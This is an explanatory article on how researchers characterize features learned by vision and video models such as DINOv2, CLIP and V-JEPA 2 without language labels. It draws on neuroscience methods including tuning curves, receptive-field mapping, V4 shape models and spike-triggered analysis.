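# Characterizing learned features in vision and video models without language labels

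## What is a visual feature, and what does it take to characterize one without words?

A visual feature is a property of an image or video that some part of a neural network responds to, such as an edge, a patch of fur or a leftward movement. Characterizing the feature means describing that property precisely enough that someone else could find it in a new image or video. Neuroscientists took up this task in the early 1950s, when they began to find single cells in the visual system that fired for particular stimuli. Interpretability researchers, who study how artificial networks work inside, have since taken it up too. Nobody designs the features of these networks. Training adjusts millions or billions of numerical weights until the network does its task well, and the features are whatever the adjusted weights compute. When a network is trained on text, researchers can use words from the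 training data to name its features, but some of the strongest vision models learn from pixels alone, so their training data provides no names.

### From pixels to activations

A convolutional network slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across an image. At each position, it multiplies each pixel under the filter by the corresponding weight, adds up the products, and replaces a negative total with zero. Suppose the filter is three pixels square, with −1 down its left column, 0 down the middle and +1 down the right. If the image is six pixels wide, with a black (0) left half and a white (1) right half, the results from left to right are 0, 3, 3, 0. The result is 3 where the filter straddles the boundary and 0 where it covers only black or only white. This filter, applied at every position, makes up one unit, which many papers call a "neuron" or "channel", and each result is the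 unit's activation at that position.

The unit responds to vertical edges, meaning that its activation rises when one is present. A diagonal edge gives at most 2 and a horizontal edge 0. The mirror image of the first picture, white on the left, gives −3, which the last step turns into 0. A plot of these values against the angle of the edge is a tuning curve. The activation also depends on contrast. A faint vertical edge, from black to mid-grey, gives only 1.5, less than the strong diagonal edge, so a single activation is not enough to determine an edge's angle.

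The nine pixels under the filter are the unit's receptive field, the part of the image that can change its activation. A unit in the next layer applies its own three-by-three filter to the first layer's outputs, so its receptive field is five by five pixels. Receptive fields keep growing with depth.

A vision transformer instead cuts the picture into square patches and turns each patch into a long list of numbers. The largest version of Meta's DINOv2 uses patches 14 pixels wide and 1,536 numbers per patch; the largest version of its successor, DINOv3, uses 16 pixels and 4,096 numbers. Each place in the list counts as one unit, with an activation at every patch. In each layer, an operation called attention mixes information between patches, so the activation at a patch of plain grey wall may depend on a dog at the far side of the picture. The receptive field can therefore be the whole image,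 and a high activation at one spot is weak evidence that the cause lies there. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) reports a form of this problem in long training runs, where more and more irrelevant patches came to resemble a chosen reference patch until an extra training objective restored the local detail.

Single units are only one way of reading a layer. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, write the activations of a layer for an image x as a vector f(x), and the response along a direction u as the product f(x)·u: multiply each activation by the matching entry of u and add. A single unit is the special case in which u has one entry of 1 and zeros elsewhere. With invented numbers, two units and three kinds of picture are enough to show why other directions matter:

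| Picture | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Direction (1, −1) | Direction (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Car | 3 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Horse | 0 | 3 | −3 | 3 |

Unit 1 does not distinguish cats from cars, and unit 2 does not distinguish cars from horses. The projection onto the direction (1, −1) is positive only for cats. The projection onto (1, 1) is highest for cars, but it is still half as high for cats and horses.

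A unit that responds to several unrelated kinds of input is polysemantic. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe one in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. They found no subtle property common to all three. A network can also have information that no single unit seems to hold. Researchers at OpenAI noticed that their model CLIP could often recognize that a photograph was taken in San Francisco, but they searched for a San Francisco unit and did not find one. They suspected that a direction, or some more complicated structure, carried the information. Sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary, are one attempt to find many such directions at once. Researchers disagree about whether most features are understandable at all. Olah and colleagues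 came to think they are after thousands of hours studying individual units, but acknowledged that many other researchers were deeply skeptical.

### Why text features come with readable evidence

To explain a unit in a language model, researchers usually collect the passages that activate it most. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2024) starts from a procedure in which GPT-4 receives five such excerpts, writes an explanation, and uses it to predict activations on five to ten new excerpts. The evidence is already in words, so if all five passages complain about late trains, GPT-4 can take a candidate label directly from the text.

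Readable evidence can still mislead. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested written explanations of neurons on sets of relevant inputs and found low scores on F1, a measure that penalizes both false alarms and misses. It also found little or no evidence that the neurons had the causal effects the explanations implied.

Five photographs contain much less to copy. Suppose they all show a brown dog on grass with its head turned to the left. The feature could represent dogs, fur, the pose, brown next to green, or a sharp outline against a blurred background, and the pixels give no reason to prefer one description over the others. Someone has to supply the candidate descriptions from outside the images and then vary the picture to choose among them.

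The models differ mainly in what they are trained to do. *DINOv2* (Oquab, Darcet et al., 2023) trains a student network to match the output of a teacher network that sees a different crop of the same photograph. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's. The student also has to fill in hidden patches. *VideoMAE* (Tong, Song et al., 2022) trains a model to reconstruct the missing pixels of a video clip after 90 to 95 percent of it has been removed. The model divides the clip into blocks two frames deep and 16 pixels square, and every visible block can exchange information with every other, so a receptive field may extend through time as well as across the picture. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes et al., 2025) uses blocks of the same size and more than a million hours of video, but its model predicts the list of numbers an encoder produces for the hidden part instead of the pixels.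 It therefore doesn't have to predict unpredictable details, such as the place of each blade of grass in a field. CLIP learns from images together with their captions.

V-JEPA 2 is the hardest of these to inspect. *Probing the Latent World* (2026) points out that V-JEPA 2, unlike models that reconstruct pixels, produces no picture for a person to look at. Such a picture helps only modestly, since it reflects what the whole network has retained and doesn't show any single unit's part in it.

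CLIP is at the other extreme. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained an image encoder and a text encoder on 400 million pairs of image and text. In each batch of N pairs, training pulled the N true pairs together in a shared space and pushed the N² − N false pairings apart. A photograph of a tiger therefore ends up near the phrase "a photo of a tiger", and a researcher can find a label by looking up the nearest phrases. Labeling a unit deep inside the image encoder takes a further step, because only the encoders' outputs are in the shared space. Some of CLIP's units respond to written words as well as images. One fires for a picture of a spider, the written word "spider", and Spider-Man, in costume or drawn.

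### Where language can enter

"Without language" can describe the model's training, the form of the description, or the judge who checks it. Work that avoids language in one of these often depends on it in another.

Vision models differ in how much language their training includes. Captions add it directly, and class labels add a little. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) compares DINOv2 with a vision transformer of the same architecture trained only to sort images into 1,000 named classes. It measures how well the sign of a single activation separates a broad group, such as primates, birds or furniture, from everything else. DINOv2 had at least one activation above the threshold for 9 of 12 groups, and the label-trained model did for 11. For primates, 30 activations passed in DINOv2 and 107 in the label-trained model. DINOv2 comes fairly close even though the comparison favours the label-trained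 model, which had learned to name the classes that make up the groups.

Human categories also influenced DINOv2's training data. Its pipeline uses no text or metadata, but Oquab and colleagues filled the training set with web images that resembled those in curated collections, including ImageNet-22k, which people had organized by noun. Photographs can also contain writing, which gives a model a way to learn about words. In *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone*, Gjølbye, Mason and colleagues (2026) printed 1,481 words and names onto 96 background photographs. For each word, they averaged the difference between a model's responses to the photographs with the lettering intact and with it scrambled, which gave one direction per word. In the two largest DINOv3 models, 60 percent of 60 country names had their capital among the ten nearest of 1,560 other entries, compared with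 55 percent in a small CLIP model and none in the largest DINOv2. A model trained only on pixels, without captions, can therefore still learn some of what words mean.

A feature can be described without words in several ways. Olah and colleagues used most of them on the curve detectors of InceptionV1, units that respond to curved lines with a radius of around 60 pixels. They synthesized images to maximize a unit's activation, and the images showed curves. They collected exemplars, the photographs in a dataset that activate the unit most. When they rotated those photographs, the unit's response fell and the response of the unit for the next orientation rose, which amounts to a tuning curve. They also set all the weights of a small network by hand, based on their understanding of how the detectors work, and found that it largely reproduced the original detectors' behavior.

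That hand-built network is close to an equation. The edge unit in the six-pixel picture has a complete one, in which its response is the sum of the right column minus the sum of the left, or zero if the result is negative. Most units have no formula that short, so they need a fitted model that predicts the unit's response to any image, whether or not a person can understand how the model works. A causal effect instead describes a unit by what changes downstream when somebody removes or alters it. Oikarinen and Weng measure this by setting a unit's activation to zero and recording how the network's accuracy and error change.

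Language can most easily re-enter the process when researchers check a description of a feature. A person who decides whether nine exemplars "belong together" may be silently naming them. Klindt and colleagues replaced the person with a computed measure of image similarity, which agreed reasonably well with human choices for the early layers of a ResNet-50, a common convolutional network. However, the measure uses another network that was itself trained to sort images into labeled classes. A check depends less on language if the description predicts a unit's activation as a number and the experimenter compares that number with the actual activation.

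### Faithful and testable

Any description of a feature, verbal or not, should be faithful and testable. It is faithful if it matches what the feature responds to and what it does across the whole range of activation, including moderate and low activations. It is testable if it predicts responses to new inputs precisely enough for an experiment to refute it.

Unit 136 in the last block of a ResNet-50 illustrates how a label can be testable but unfaithful. The images that activate it most show snow and skiing, so someone who looked only at those would label it "snow and skiing". That label is testable because it implies that a dog on a summer lawn should not activate the unit, whereas a label like "a wintry mood" would be hard to refute with any picture. But "snow and skiing" is unfaithful, because Oikarinen and Weng found that the unit responds to dog-like animals at lower activations. Sled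 dogs might explain the link between snow and dogs, but that is another hypothesis, which photos of dogs indoors could refute.

Oikarinen and Weng measured how much a unit's weaker responses matter by removing the network's units one at a time. On average, the 15 images that activated a unit most accounted for 0.258 percent of its total effect on the network's output, and the top tenth of all images for about 31 percent. Those 15 images are 0.03 percent of the 50,000 tested, so each had roughly eight times the average effect, but a label drawn from them still leaves out nearly all of what the unit does. The total ignores whether a change helps or harms, so many tiny shifts can add up, and it doesn't show that every weak response matters to some decision. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) also suggests that weaker responses matter.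 It reports that a unit's highest and lowest activations have different kinds of explanation, and that in preliminary experiments the network used several activation ranges to make its decisions.

Olah and colleagues wanted claims about small parts of a network to be falsifiable. Someone who understands a part should be able to predict what happens when its weights are edited. They gave seven arguments that the curve detectors detect curves, but conceded that together these could not rule out that the detectors also fire for some other, rare stimulus.

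## How did neuroscientists find what a neuron responds to by choosing stimuli?

Olah and colleagues could inspect the weights of their curve detectors, but a neuroscientist who records from a living neuron usually has only its output, a train of brief electrical pulses called spikes. Most of the evidence therefore has to come from how the spikes change with the picture shown. In the 1950s the pictures were spots of light. Stephen Kuffler used them in 1953 to show that ganglion cells in cats, the neurons that carry signals out of the eye, have round receptive fields. In some of these cells, light at the centre raises the firing rate and light in the surrounding ring lowers it, and in others the effects are reversed.

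David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel tried the same spots on cells in the cat's primary visual cortex (V1), where signals from the eyes first reach the cortex, but the cells did not fire. *The life of the cortical column*, a history of this research, describes how they made progress by accident in 1958. After several hours with one cell, they inserted a glass slide with a black dot into their instrument, and the cell fired in a rapid burst. It was responding to the faint straight shadow that the edge of the glass cast on the retina, not to the dot, and it responded only when the shadow was at a particular angle.

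Hubel and Wiesel (1959), in *Receptive Fields of Single Neurones in the Cat's Striate Cortex*, explained such cells by mapping their receptive fields. They shone a spot of light one degree across, about the width of a little finger at arm's length, on one place after another and marked where it raised or lowered the firing rate. Light in a narrow vertical strip excited one cell, and light on either side of the strip inhibited it. A small spot in the strip drove the cell weakly, and a spot covering the whole field had no effect. A vertical slit of light, one degree by eight, drove it strongly. The response fell as they rotated the slit away from vertical, and a horizontal slit produced no response because it covered only a little of the excitatory strip and more of the inhibitory regions beside it. The three-by-three edge filter works the same way, with positive and negative weights in place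 of excitatory and inhibitory regions.

### Measuring a tuning curve

The modern experiment begins, like Hubel and Wiesel's, by finding the neuron's receptive field. The experimenter then varies one property of the stimulus and fixes the rest. The property is often the direction in which a grating, a pattern of parallel light and dark stripes, drifts across the field, while its size, contrast, speed and stripe width stay the same. A neuron's response to the same stimulus varies between showings, so the experimenter must show each stimulus several times. *Orientation Tuning Depends on Spatial Frequency in Mouse Visual Cortex* used 12 directions and 5 to 10 repetitions of each. Mazurek, Kager and Van Hooser (2014), in *Robust quantification of orientation selectivity and direction selectivity*, also subtract the neuron's activity during a blank screen, so the plot shows only what the stimulus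 adds.

The next step is to fit a smooth curve to the averages. The mouse study used two bell-shaped bumps on a constant baseline:

R(θ) = α₀ + α₁ exp(−(θ − θ₀)² / 2σ²) + α₂ exp(−(θ − θ₁)² / 2σ²)

Here R(θ) is the response to direction θ, θ₀ is the preferred direction (the one that gives the largest response), and θ₁ is the opposite, or null, direction. The heights α₁ and α₂ can differ, but the bumps share a width σ. Experimenters usually report the half width at half height, which is the angle from the preferred direction at which the bump falls to half its height. This angle is about 1.18σ, or about 24 degrees if σ is 20 degrees.

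The fitted curve can be tested because it predicts the neuron's response at every angle, including angles the experimenter didn't show. If the experiment used 12 directions spaced 30 degrees apart, the experimenter could then show a grating halfway between two of them and compare the neuron's response with the prediction.

Noise can make a neuron look selective when it is not. A common index of orientation selectivity takes the response at the preferred orientation, subtracts the response at right angles to it, and divides the result by the response at the preferred orientation. Mazurek and colleagues simulated a cell with no orientation preference, added noise to ten trials per direction, and got an index of 0.58 where the true value was zero. The index is biased because the experimenter defines the preferred orientation as whichever one happens to produce the largest response.

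They found that another measure, which uses every response, was more accurate. It represents each response as an arrow whose length is the firing rate and whose angle is twice the stimulus orientation, so that orientations at right angles point in opposite directions. It adds the arrows and divides the length of the resulting arrow by the sum of the individual lengths. Suppose an unselective cell happens to give 5, 7, 5 and 4 spikes per second at 0, 45, 90 and 135 degrees. The simple index is (7 − 4)/7, or 0.43. In the arrow measure, the responses at 0 and 90 degrees cancel, those at 45 and 135 degrees leave an arrow of length 3, and the result is 3/21, or 0.14.

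### Simple cells, complex cells and direction

Hubel and Wiesel (1962), in *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex*, sorted 303 cells by whether a map made with spots could predict responses to other stimuli. They classed 233 as simple. For these cells, the excitatory and inhibitory regions usually predicted, at least qualitatively, how the cell would respond to a stationary or moving shape. Turning the shape more than 5 to 10 degrees from the best angle usually weakened the response greatly or abolished it. However, they had studied 117 of the 233 mainly with moving stimuli, without making a full map, and acknowledged that further study might have shown some of those to be complex.

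The other 70 were complex cells, for which spot maps failed. One did not respond to round spots of any size. Hubel and Wiesel tried many shapes before they found that it responded to a thin horizontal slit. The slit's exact position within the three-degree field was not critical, although the cell fired when the slit was turned on in the lower half and when it was turned off in the upper half. This tolerance is an invariance, meaning that a change in the stimulus leaves the response nearly the same. A spot map cannot reveal it because the cell does not respond to spots anywhere in the field.

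Some cortical cells also responded differently to a slit crossing the field in opposite directions. One did not respond to stationary spots and fired only when a suitably angled slit moved up and to the right. Horace Barlow and Richard Hill reported direction-selective ganglion cells in the rabbit's retina in 1963. Virgili and Marre (2025), in *Retinal processing of natural scenes*, describe such cells as firing strongly for motion in the preferred direction and little or not at all for the reverse. The comparison is well controlled because the bar, path and speed stay the same and only the order of positions changes. If a cell fires 10 spikes per second for one direction and 1 for the other, its direction index is (10 − 1)/10, or 0.9.

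In monkeys, most neurons in the middle temporal area (MT) are direction-selective, and researchers could compare a neuron's tuning with the animal's own judgements of motion. A neuron's tuning curve is flat at its peak, so a small change of direction there hardly alters the firing rate. Butts and Goldman (2006), in *Tuning Curves, Neuronal Variability, and Sensory Coding*, calculated how much a model neuron's response narrows down which stimulus was present. With little noise, the neuron was most informative about stimuli 37 degrees to either side of the peak, near the steepest part of the curve. With four times the noise, it was most informative at the peak. Butts and Goldman used this result to reconcile two MT experiments whose different discrimination tasks had favoured different parts of the curve. A label taken from the peak, such as "leftward-motion neuron", can therefore omit the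 stimuli that the neuron distinguishes best.

### When nobody knows which property to vary

Hubel and Wiesel could rotate a slit once they knew that angle mattered. Choosing stimuli is much harder further along the ventral pathway, the chain of areas from V1 through V4 to inferotemporal cortex that supports object recognition. Many cells at its far end respond poorly to bars and gratings, and an object has no obvious list of properties to adjust one at a time. *Transformation of shape information in the ventral pathway* (Connor, Brincat and Pasupathy, 2007) describes the pathway's task as turning complex and variable signals from the retina into compact, stable representations of shape.

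Around 1970 Charles Gross and colleagues found inferotemporal cells in monkeys that responded to the silhouette of a hand, and later they and others found cells that responded to faces. Responses to a few photographs of faces don't establish that a cell is face-selective, so experimenters also show many other objects and faces with their parts scrambled. If a scrambled face keeps the eyes, mouth and colours but no longer drives the cell, the arrangement of the parts must matter. "Face" is a category, so it gives no tuning curve, but experimenters can still test whether a cell is face-selective by checking that new faces drive it and other new objects, such as clocks, do not. Winrich Freiwald, Doris Tsao and Margaret Livingstone later obtained tuning curves within the category by varying 19 properties of cartoon faces, such as the distance between the eyes. Many cells responded most at one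 extreme of a property's range.

Keiji Tanaka and colleagues developed a more general procedure in the early 1990s. They showed a monkey a large collection of real objects while recording from one inferotemporal cell, and chose the object that drove the cell most strongly. They then made a picture of that object and simplified it step by step, removing a part, flattening a texture or replacing an outline with a plain geometric shape. They undid any change that weakened the response, and stopped at the simplest pattern that still drove the cell about as strongly as the object had. In one case, a tiger's head seen from above was reduced to a white square with two black rectangles on it.

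That result is more precise than "responds to tigers". It predicts that the cell will respond to a square with two rectangles even in a picture unrelated to animals, and that the response will drop if the rectangles are removed. But each step of the procedure starts from the last successful picture, so the final pattern depends on the first object and on which simplifications the experimenters thought of. Another object might have led to a quite different pattern that drove the cell equally well.

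### Boundary shape in area V4

Earlier work had suggested that many cells in V4, an area midway along the ventral pathway, respond to curves and angles. Before recording for *Shape Representation in Area V4* (2001), Pasupathy and Connor built a set of shapes by joining convex and concave pieces of outline into closed silhouettes such as teardrops, crescents and stars. The set has 51 shapes at up to eight rotations each. Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair later showed it to an artificial network in *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network*. They count 362 pictures, while the original paper gives 366.

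Pasupathy and Connor isolated 409 neurons in two monkeys and chose 222 that responded to curves, angles or similar shapes in preliminary tests. They finished at least three rounds of the full set of stimuli with 109 of these. They often skipped cells that seemed sensitive only to the angle of a bar, so their results describe one group of V4 cells, not the whole area.

No cell responded to only one overall shape. One responded to crescents, triangles, teardrops and four-pointed stars, and what the effective shapes had in common was a sharp point at the bottom left. To express this as an equation, Pasupathy and Connor divided each outline into four to eight pieces and described each piece p by its curvature c and its angular position a around the shape's centre. Curvature runs from −1 for a sharp notch through 0 for a straight edge to 1 for a sharp point. Position is 0 degrees at the right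 and 90 at the top. The predicted response is

r = maxₚ [ k · exp(−(cₚ − μ_c)² / 2σ_c²) · exp(−(aₚ − μ_a)² / 2σ_a²) ]

The two exponentials are bell-shaped tuning curves, one for curvature and one for position, and k sets the overall height. A piece of the outline scores high only if it matches both. The prediction is the highest score of any piece, so the rest of the outline doesn't affect it.

For the cell with the bottom-left preference, the fit gave μ_c = 1.0, σ_c = 0.42, μ_a = 229.6 degrees and σ_a = 26.7 degrees. The model predicts a response of about 0.98k to a three-pointed shape with a sharp point at 225 degrees. If the nearest sharp point is at 180 degrees instead, that point contributes only about 0.18k, and a shallow concavity (c = −0.3) at 225 degrees contributes less than 0.01k. The model can therefore predict a response to any silhouette that can be divided into such pieces.

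Across the 109 cells, the median correlation between predicted and measured responses was 0.46. It rose to 0.57 when the model also included the curvature of the two neighbouring pieces. For models based on the angle of straight edges, it was only 0.21. A correlation of 0.57 accounts for about a third of the variation in a cell's responses, but Pasupathy and Connor estimated that 42 percent of the variation was noise that no model could predict. On that estimate, the median model captured about 55 percent of the predictable variation.

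They also fitted the larger model to two thirds of the shapes and predicted responses to the remaining third. The median correlation was 0.48 on the held-out shapes and 0.61 on the fitted ones. Using the same noise estimate, a correlation of 0.48 means the model explains roughly 40 percent of the predictable variation, which is a fairer measure of how well it handles new shapes. The test is still somewhat lenient because they split the shapes at random, so the fitted shapes could include rotated copies of a held-out teardrop.

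Pasupathy and Connor also used stimuli outside the original set to test 29 cells that responded to sharp points. They varied the direction in which a teardrop's point faced and how far they shifted it sideways. If the cells respond to the point's position relative to the object's centre, the best sideways shift should change as the point turns, so that the tip stays in nearly the same place. The best shift changed in the predicted direction in 23 of the 29 cells.

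### Properties that the designer left out

Pasupathy and Connor acknowledged that many of their cells might respond best to something well outside the stimulus set. Every silhouette had a uniform colour, sharp edges and the same distance from the monkey. Oleskiw and colleagues later varied the sharpness of the edges. Entezari and Bair report in *Artiphysiology reveals visual preferences underlying V4-like blur selectivity* that, in that experiment, some V4 neurons that researchers had believed to be tuned for boundary shape responded most to shapes with an intermediate amount of blur. The curvature model could not have revealed this, because every picture used to fit it had sharp edges.

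An experimenter also doesn't have time to vary every property. Pasupathy and Connor showed five pictures in each 3.75-second trial, so five rounds of 366 pictures took about 23 minutes, excluding pauses. Showing each shape at seven levels of blur would extend that to more than two and a half hours, and adding another property would multiply the time again. Properties can also interact. The mouse study found that orientation tuning depends on spatial frequency, the fineness of the stripes, so a tuning curve measured at one stripe width may not hold at another.

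Virgili and Marre say the difficulty arises because the researcher usually has to guess that a neuron encodes some feature before testing whether it does. Photographs and films of natural scenes seem to avoid this problem, since they vary in many ways that nobody chose.

### Artificial or natural stimuli?

Two essays in the same issue of *Nature Neuroscience* disagreed about how to use natural stimuli. *A natural approach to studying vision* (Felsen and Dan, 2005) argued that they are vital because the goal is to understand how the visual system handles what animals encounter, while most ideas at the time came from simple, controlled stimuli. *In praise of artifice* (Rust and Movshon, 2005) replied that experimenters should use artificial images to build models and natural images to test them.

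Rust and Movshon's best argument for artificial stimuli is that the features in a photograph are correlated. An edge usually continues beyond the receptive field, borders a texture and comes with a change of brightness. If a neuron fires, any of these may be the cause, and separating them requires assumptions about how the neuron works, which is what the experiment was supposed to discover. With a grating, the experimenter can change one property and hold the others fixed. Rust and Movshon also noted that the older standard model of V1 had failed in several ways, for example by ignoring how a pattern outside the receptive field can suppress a response, and that researchers had found every correction with artificial stimuli.

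They also claimed that nobody had shown a V1 response to natural images that the corrected model could not explain. This claim is much weaker. They admitted that nobody could yet fit the full model to an individual cell, so it had never been tested directly in that way.

The best evidence for the other side came from Felsen, Touryan and colleagues (2005), in *Cortical Sensitivity to Visual Features in Natural Scenes*. They recorded from V1 in anaesthetized cats and estimated the light-and-dark pattern, or pair of patterns, each cell was selective for. For every natural image, they built a random-looking one with the same overall contrast and the same amount of that pattern. If the pattern alone determined the response, both images should have evoked the same response. In all 14 complex cells tested, responses rose more steeply with the amount of the pattern in natural images than in the random-looking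 ones. In 14 simple cells, there was no significant difference.

Felsen and colleagues traced the effect to phase, the alignment of the waves of light and dark that make up an image. In natural scenes, this alignment produces sharp edges and contours. Existing models of complex cells did not predict the effect. The finding depended on artificial images as much as on natural ones, because only a comparison with the matched random pictures could rule out the pattern itself as the cause.

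Later results are mixed on whether models built from simple stimuli can predict responses to natural scenes. Medical Xpress (2008) reported that Mante and colleagues had fitted a model of early visual neurons using gratings of different brightness and contrast, and that it also predicted responses to natural scenes. Virgili and Marre, however, conclude that models built around a single filter generalize poorly to natural scenes even in the retina. *Retinal Encoding of Natural Scenes* (2022) counts about 40 types of ganglion cell in the mouse and argues that finding out what most of them do will probably require complex natural stimuli.

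Rust and Movshon made an exception for higher areas, where natural images may be the best or even the only way to begin. Tanaka's procedure fits this exception, since it used real objects to find a first clue and simplified pictures to test it. V4's sensitivity to blur could have been discovered the same way. Photographs with out-of-focus backgrounds would have included blur from the start, but an experimenter would still have needed sharp and blurred copies of the same shape to show that the neurons were responding to the blur.

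## How does system identification turn recorded responses into a model of a neuron?

System identification relies less on guessing which property of the stimulus matters than a tuning curve does. The experimenter shows a neuron a large and varied set of images, records its response to each, and fits a model that predicts the response to any image. The experimenter then studies the model to learn what the neuron responds to. This is easy when the model is a single filter and much harder when it has millions of weights, but larger models usually predict better.

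### Recovering a filter from noise

The simplest model in common use is the linear-nonlinear model:

r = f(w·x)

Here x is the image as a list of pixel brightnesses relative to mid-grey, w is a filter with one weight per pixel, and r is the predicted firing rate. The product w·x measures how well the image matches the filter. The function f turns the match into a firing rate, for example by replacing negative values with zero. The three-by-three edge unit has this form. For a neuron, the experimenter has to estimate the weights from spikes.

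The usual stimulus is Gaussian white noise, a flickering field in which each pixel takes a random brightness from a bell-shaped distribution, independently of the others. The experimenter averages the images that came just before a spike. This spike-triggered average is the estimate of w. An invented cell with two pixels is enough to show why it works. Suppose w is (1, −1), so that the cell prefers a bright left pixel and a dark right one, and f replaces negative values with zero:

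| Image (left, right) | w·x | Spikes |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| (0, −2) | 2 | 2 |
| (1, −1) | 2 | 2 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| (−1, −1) | 0 | 0 |
| (−1, 1) | −2 | 0 |
| (−2, 0) | −2 | 0 |
| (0, 2) | −2 | 0 |

Over the six spikes, the left pixel averages (4 + 0 + 2)/6 = 1 and the right pixel averages (0 − 4 − 2)/6 = −1, so the average image is (1, −1), which is the filter w. The first image is w + (1, 1), and the second is w − (1, 1). Brightening or darkening both pixels equally doesn't change w·x, so these two images evoke the same number of spikes, and the added and subtracted (1, 1) cancel in the average.

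Samengo and Gollisch (2012), in *Spike-triggered covariance*, give the general version of this argument, which they credit to Chichilnisky. Every image has a mirror image on the other side of the filter's axis, with the same contrast and the same match to the filter. If the experimenter shows both equally often, everything at right angles to w cancels. Gaussian white noise meets this condition because an image's probability depends only on its overall contrast. If the noise has variance σ², the average works out as

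spike-triggered average = σ² · ( E[f′(w·x)] / E[f(w·x)] ) · w

where E is the average over all images and f′ is the slope of f. Everything in front of w is a single number, so the shape of f changes the length of the estimate but not its pattern. *Spike-Triggered Descent* (2020) attributes this result to Bussgang. Once the experimenter has the pattern, a plot of the average firing rate against w·x gives f.

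The symmetry is essential. If the experimenter drops (0, −2) from the table, the average over the remaining four spikes becomes (1.5, −0.5), which puts most of the weight on the left pixel. Showing the same seven images a thousand times would not correct this because, as Samengo and Gollisch stress, this kind of bias does not shrink as the data grow.

### When the average is blank

To reproduce a complex cell's tolerance for shifts in a bar's position, a standard model uses two filters and adds the squares of the two matches:

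r = (w₁·x)² + (w₂·x)²

Swapping an image's light and dark pixels changes the sign of both matches but not their squares. The image and its negative therefore evoke equal numbers of spikes, and the two average to plain grey. As a result, the spike-triggered average is zero even if the cell is highly selective. *Neural Logic, Invariance, and the Retina* (Dehghani, 2026) simulated the problem with 120,000 random stimuli. The correlation between the spike-triggered average and the true filter was 0.990 for a linear-nonlinear unit and 0.061 for a unit that squared its match to one filter.

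The spikes still carry information about the filters, but it is in the spread of the images that precede them. This cell fires most when an image matches w₁ strongly in either sign, so images with extreme matches are over-represented before spikes. Suppose that w₁ and w₂ have length 1 and lie at right angles, and that the noise has variance 1. Let y₁ and y₂ be an image's matches to the two filters. The variance along w₁ among the images that precede spikes is

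E[y₁²(y₁² + y₂²)] / E[y₁² + y₂²] = (3 + 1) / (1 + 1) = 2

The 3 is the average fourth power of a Gaussian variable with variance 1. The variance is also 2 along w₂, and it stays at 1 in every direction at right angles to both. Spike-triggered covariance finds the directions whose variance has changed by computing the covariance matrix of the images that precede spikes and taking its eigenvectors, the directions along which the matrix only stretches or shrinks. With 400-pixel images, the variance should be near 2 along two of the eigenvectors and near 1 along the other 398. In Dehghani's simulation, this method recovered the squared unit's filter with a correlation of 0.989.

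The method recovers the plane that contains w₁ and w₂ here, but not the two filters themselves. Every direction in the plane has a variance of 2, so the computer may return any two directions in it that are at right angles. For this model, every such pair predicts the same response to every image, so the ambiguity does not affect the model's predictions. But it does mean that a researcher should not treat the two patterns in a published figure as two physical parts of the cell.

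Samengo and Gollisch also describe how covariance analysis misses a filter when f is an exponential function of the match, because the variance along the filter does not change. The spike-triggered average still finds the filter, so experimenters usually compute both. With limited data, the variances of irrelevant directions scatter around 1 and can hide a weak filter. *Learning quadratic receptive fields from neural responses to natural stimuli* (2012) adds that covariance analysis is feasible only if the neuron has few filters.

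### Filters in space and time

In these methods, x can also list the pixels of the last several frames instead of a single image, and w then has a weight for each pixel in each frame. Adelson and Bergen (1985), in *Spatiotemporal energy models for the perception of motion*, treated a film as a block with two dimensions of space and one of time. A bar that moves steadily leaves a slanted trace through the block, and the slant gives its velocity, so detecting motion is much like detecting a tilted edge.

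In a simple example, a bar occupies one of three positions in each of three frames. A filter for rightward motion has a weight of 1 at position 1 in the first frame, position 2 in the second and position 3 in the third, and 0 everywhere else. A bar moving right lands on a weight of 1 in every frame and scores 3, while a bar moving left does so only in the middle frame and scores 1.

The output of a single filter of this kind still depends on where the bar or stripe is at each moment. Adelson and Bergen therefore used pairs of filters with the same slant, whose light and dark bands are a quarter of a cycle apart. If a drifting grating gives A cos φ in one filter, it gives A sin φ in the other, where φ is the position of the stripes within their cycle. The squares of these outputs add up to A². This sum, called the motion energy, depends on direction and contrast but not on the position of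 the stripes. Direction-selective complex cells have the same invariance. A final, opponent stage subtracts the energy for one direction from the energy for the other.

The Reichardt model, an older model of motion detection, compares the signal at one point with a delayed signal from another. Emerson, Bergen and Adelson (1991) noted that it can be mathematically equivalent to the motion energy model after the opponent stage. But no stage of the Reichardt model corresponds to the motion energy itself, so recordings from complex cells could help decide between the two models.

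Real cells seem to need more filters than the two in the equation. *Inference of nonlinear receptive field subunits with spike-triggered clustering* analyzed V1 responses to flickering bars by sorting the stimuli that preceded spikes into groups and deriving one filter from each group. The model that predicted best had four filters for a simple cell and eight for a complex cell. Each cell's filters looked alike but were in slightly different positions, as they would be if the complex cell received input from several simple cells.

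### Scoring a model fairly

A model with enough weights can reproduce its training data by memorizing the noise, so researchers score it on held-out images, as Pasupathy and Connor did with their shapes. In *Using deep learning to probe the neural code for images*, Kindel, Christensen and Zylberberg (2019) used recordings of V1 neurons in anaesthetized monkeys that saw 270 natural images 20 times each. They trained a convolutional network on 66 percent of the images, used 14 percent to decide when to stop training, and tested it on the other 20 percent. They chose the network's design on 37 neurons and reported results for 355 others.

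Noise also limits how high a score can go. Even an average over 20 showings differs from the neuron's true mean response, so a perfect model would not reach a correlation of 1. The highest correlation it could reach is called the noise ceiling. Kindel and colleagues estimated it by drawing artificial responses with the same means and spreads as the real ones and correlating their averages with the recorded averages. They then divided each model's correlation by the ceiling. For example, a raw correlation of 0.4 under a ceiling of 0.8 gives a normalized score of 0.5.

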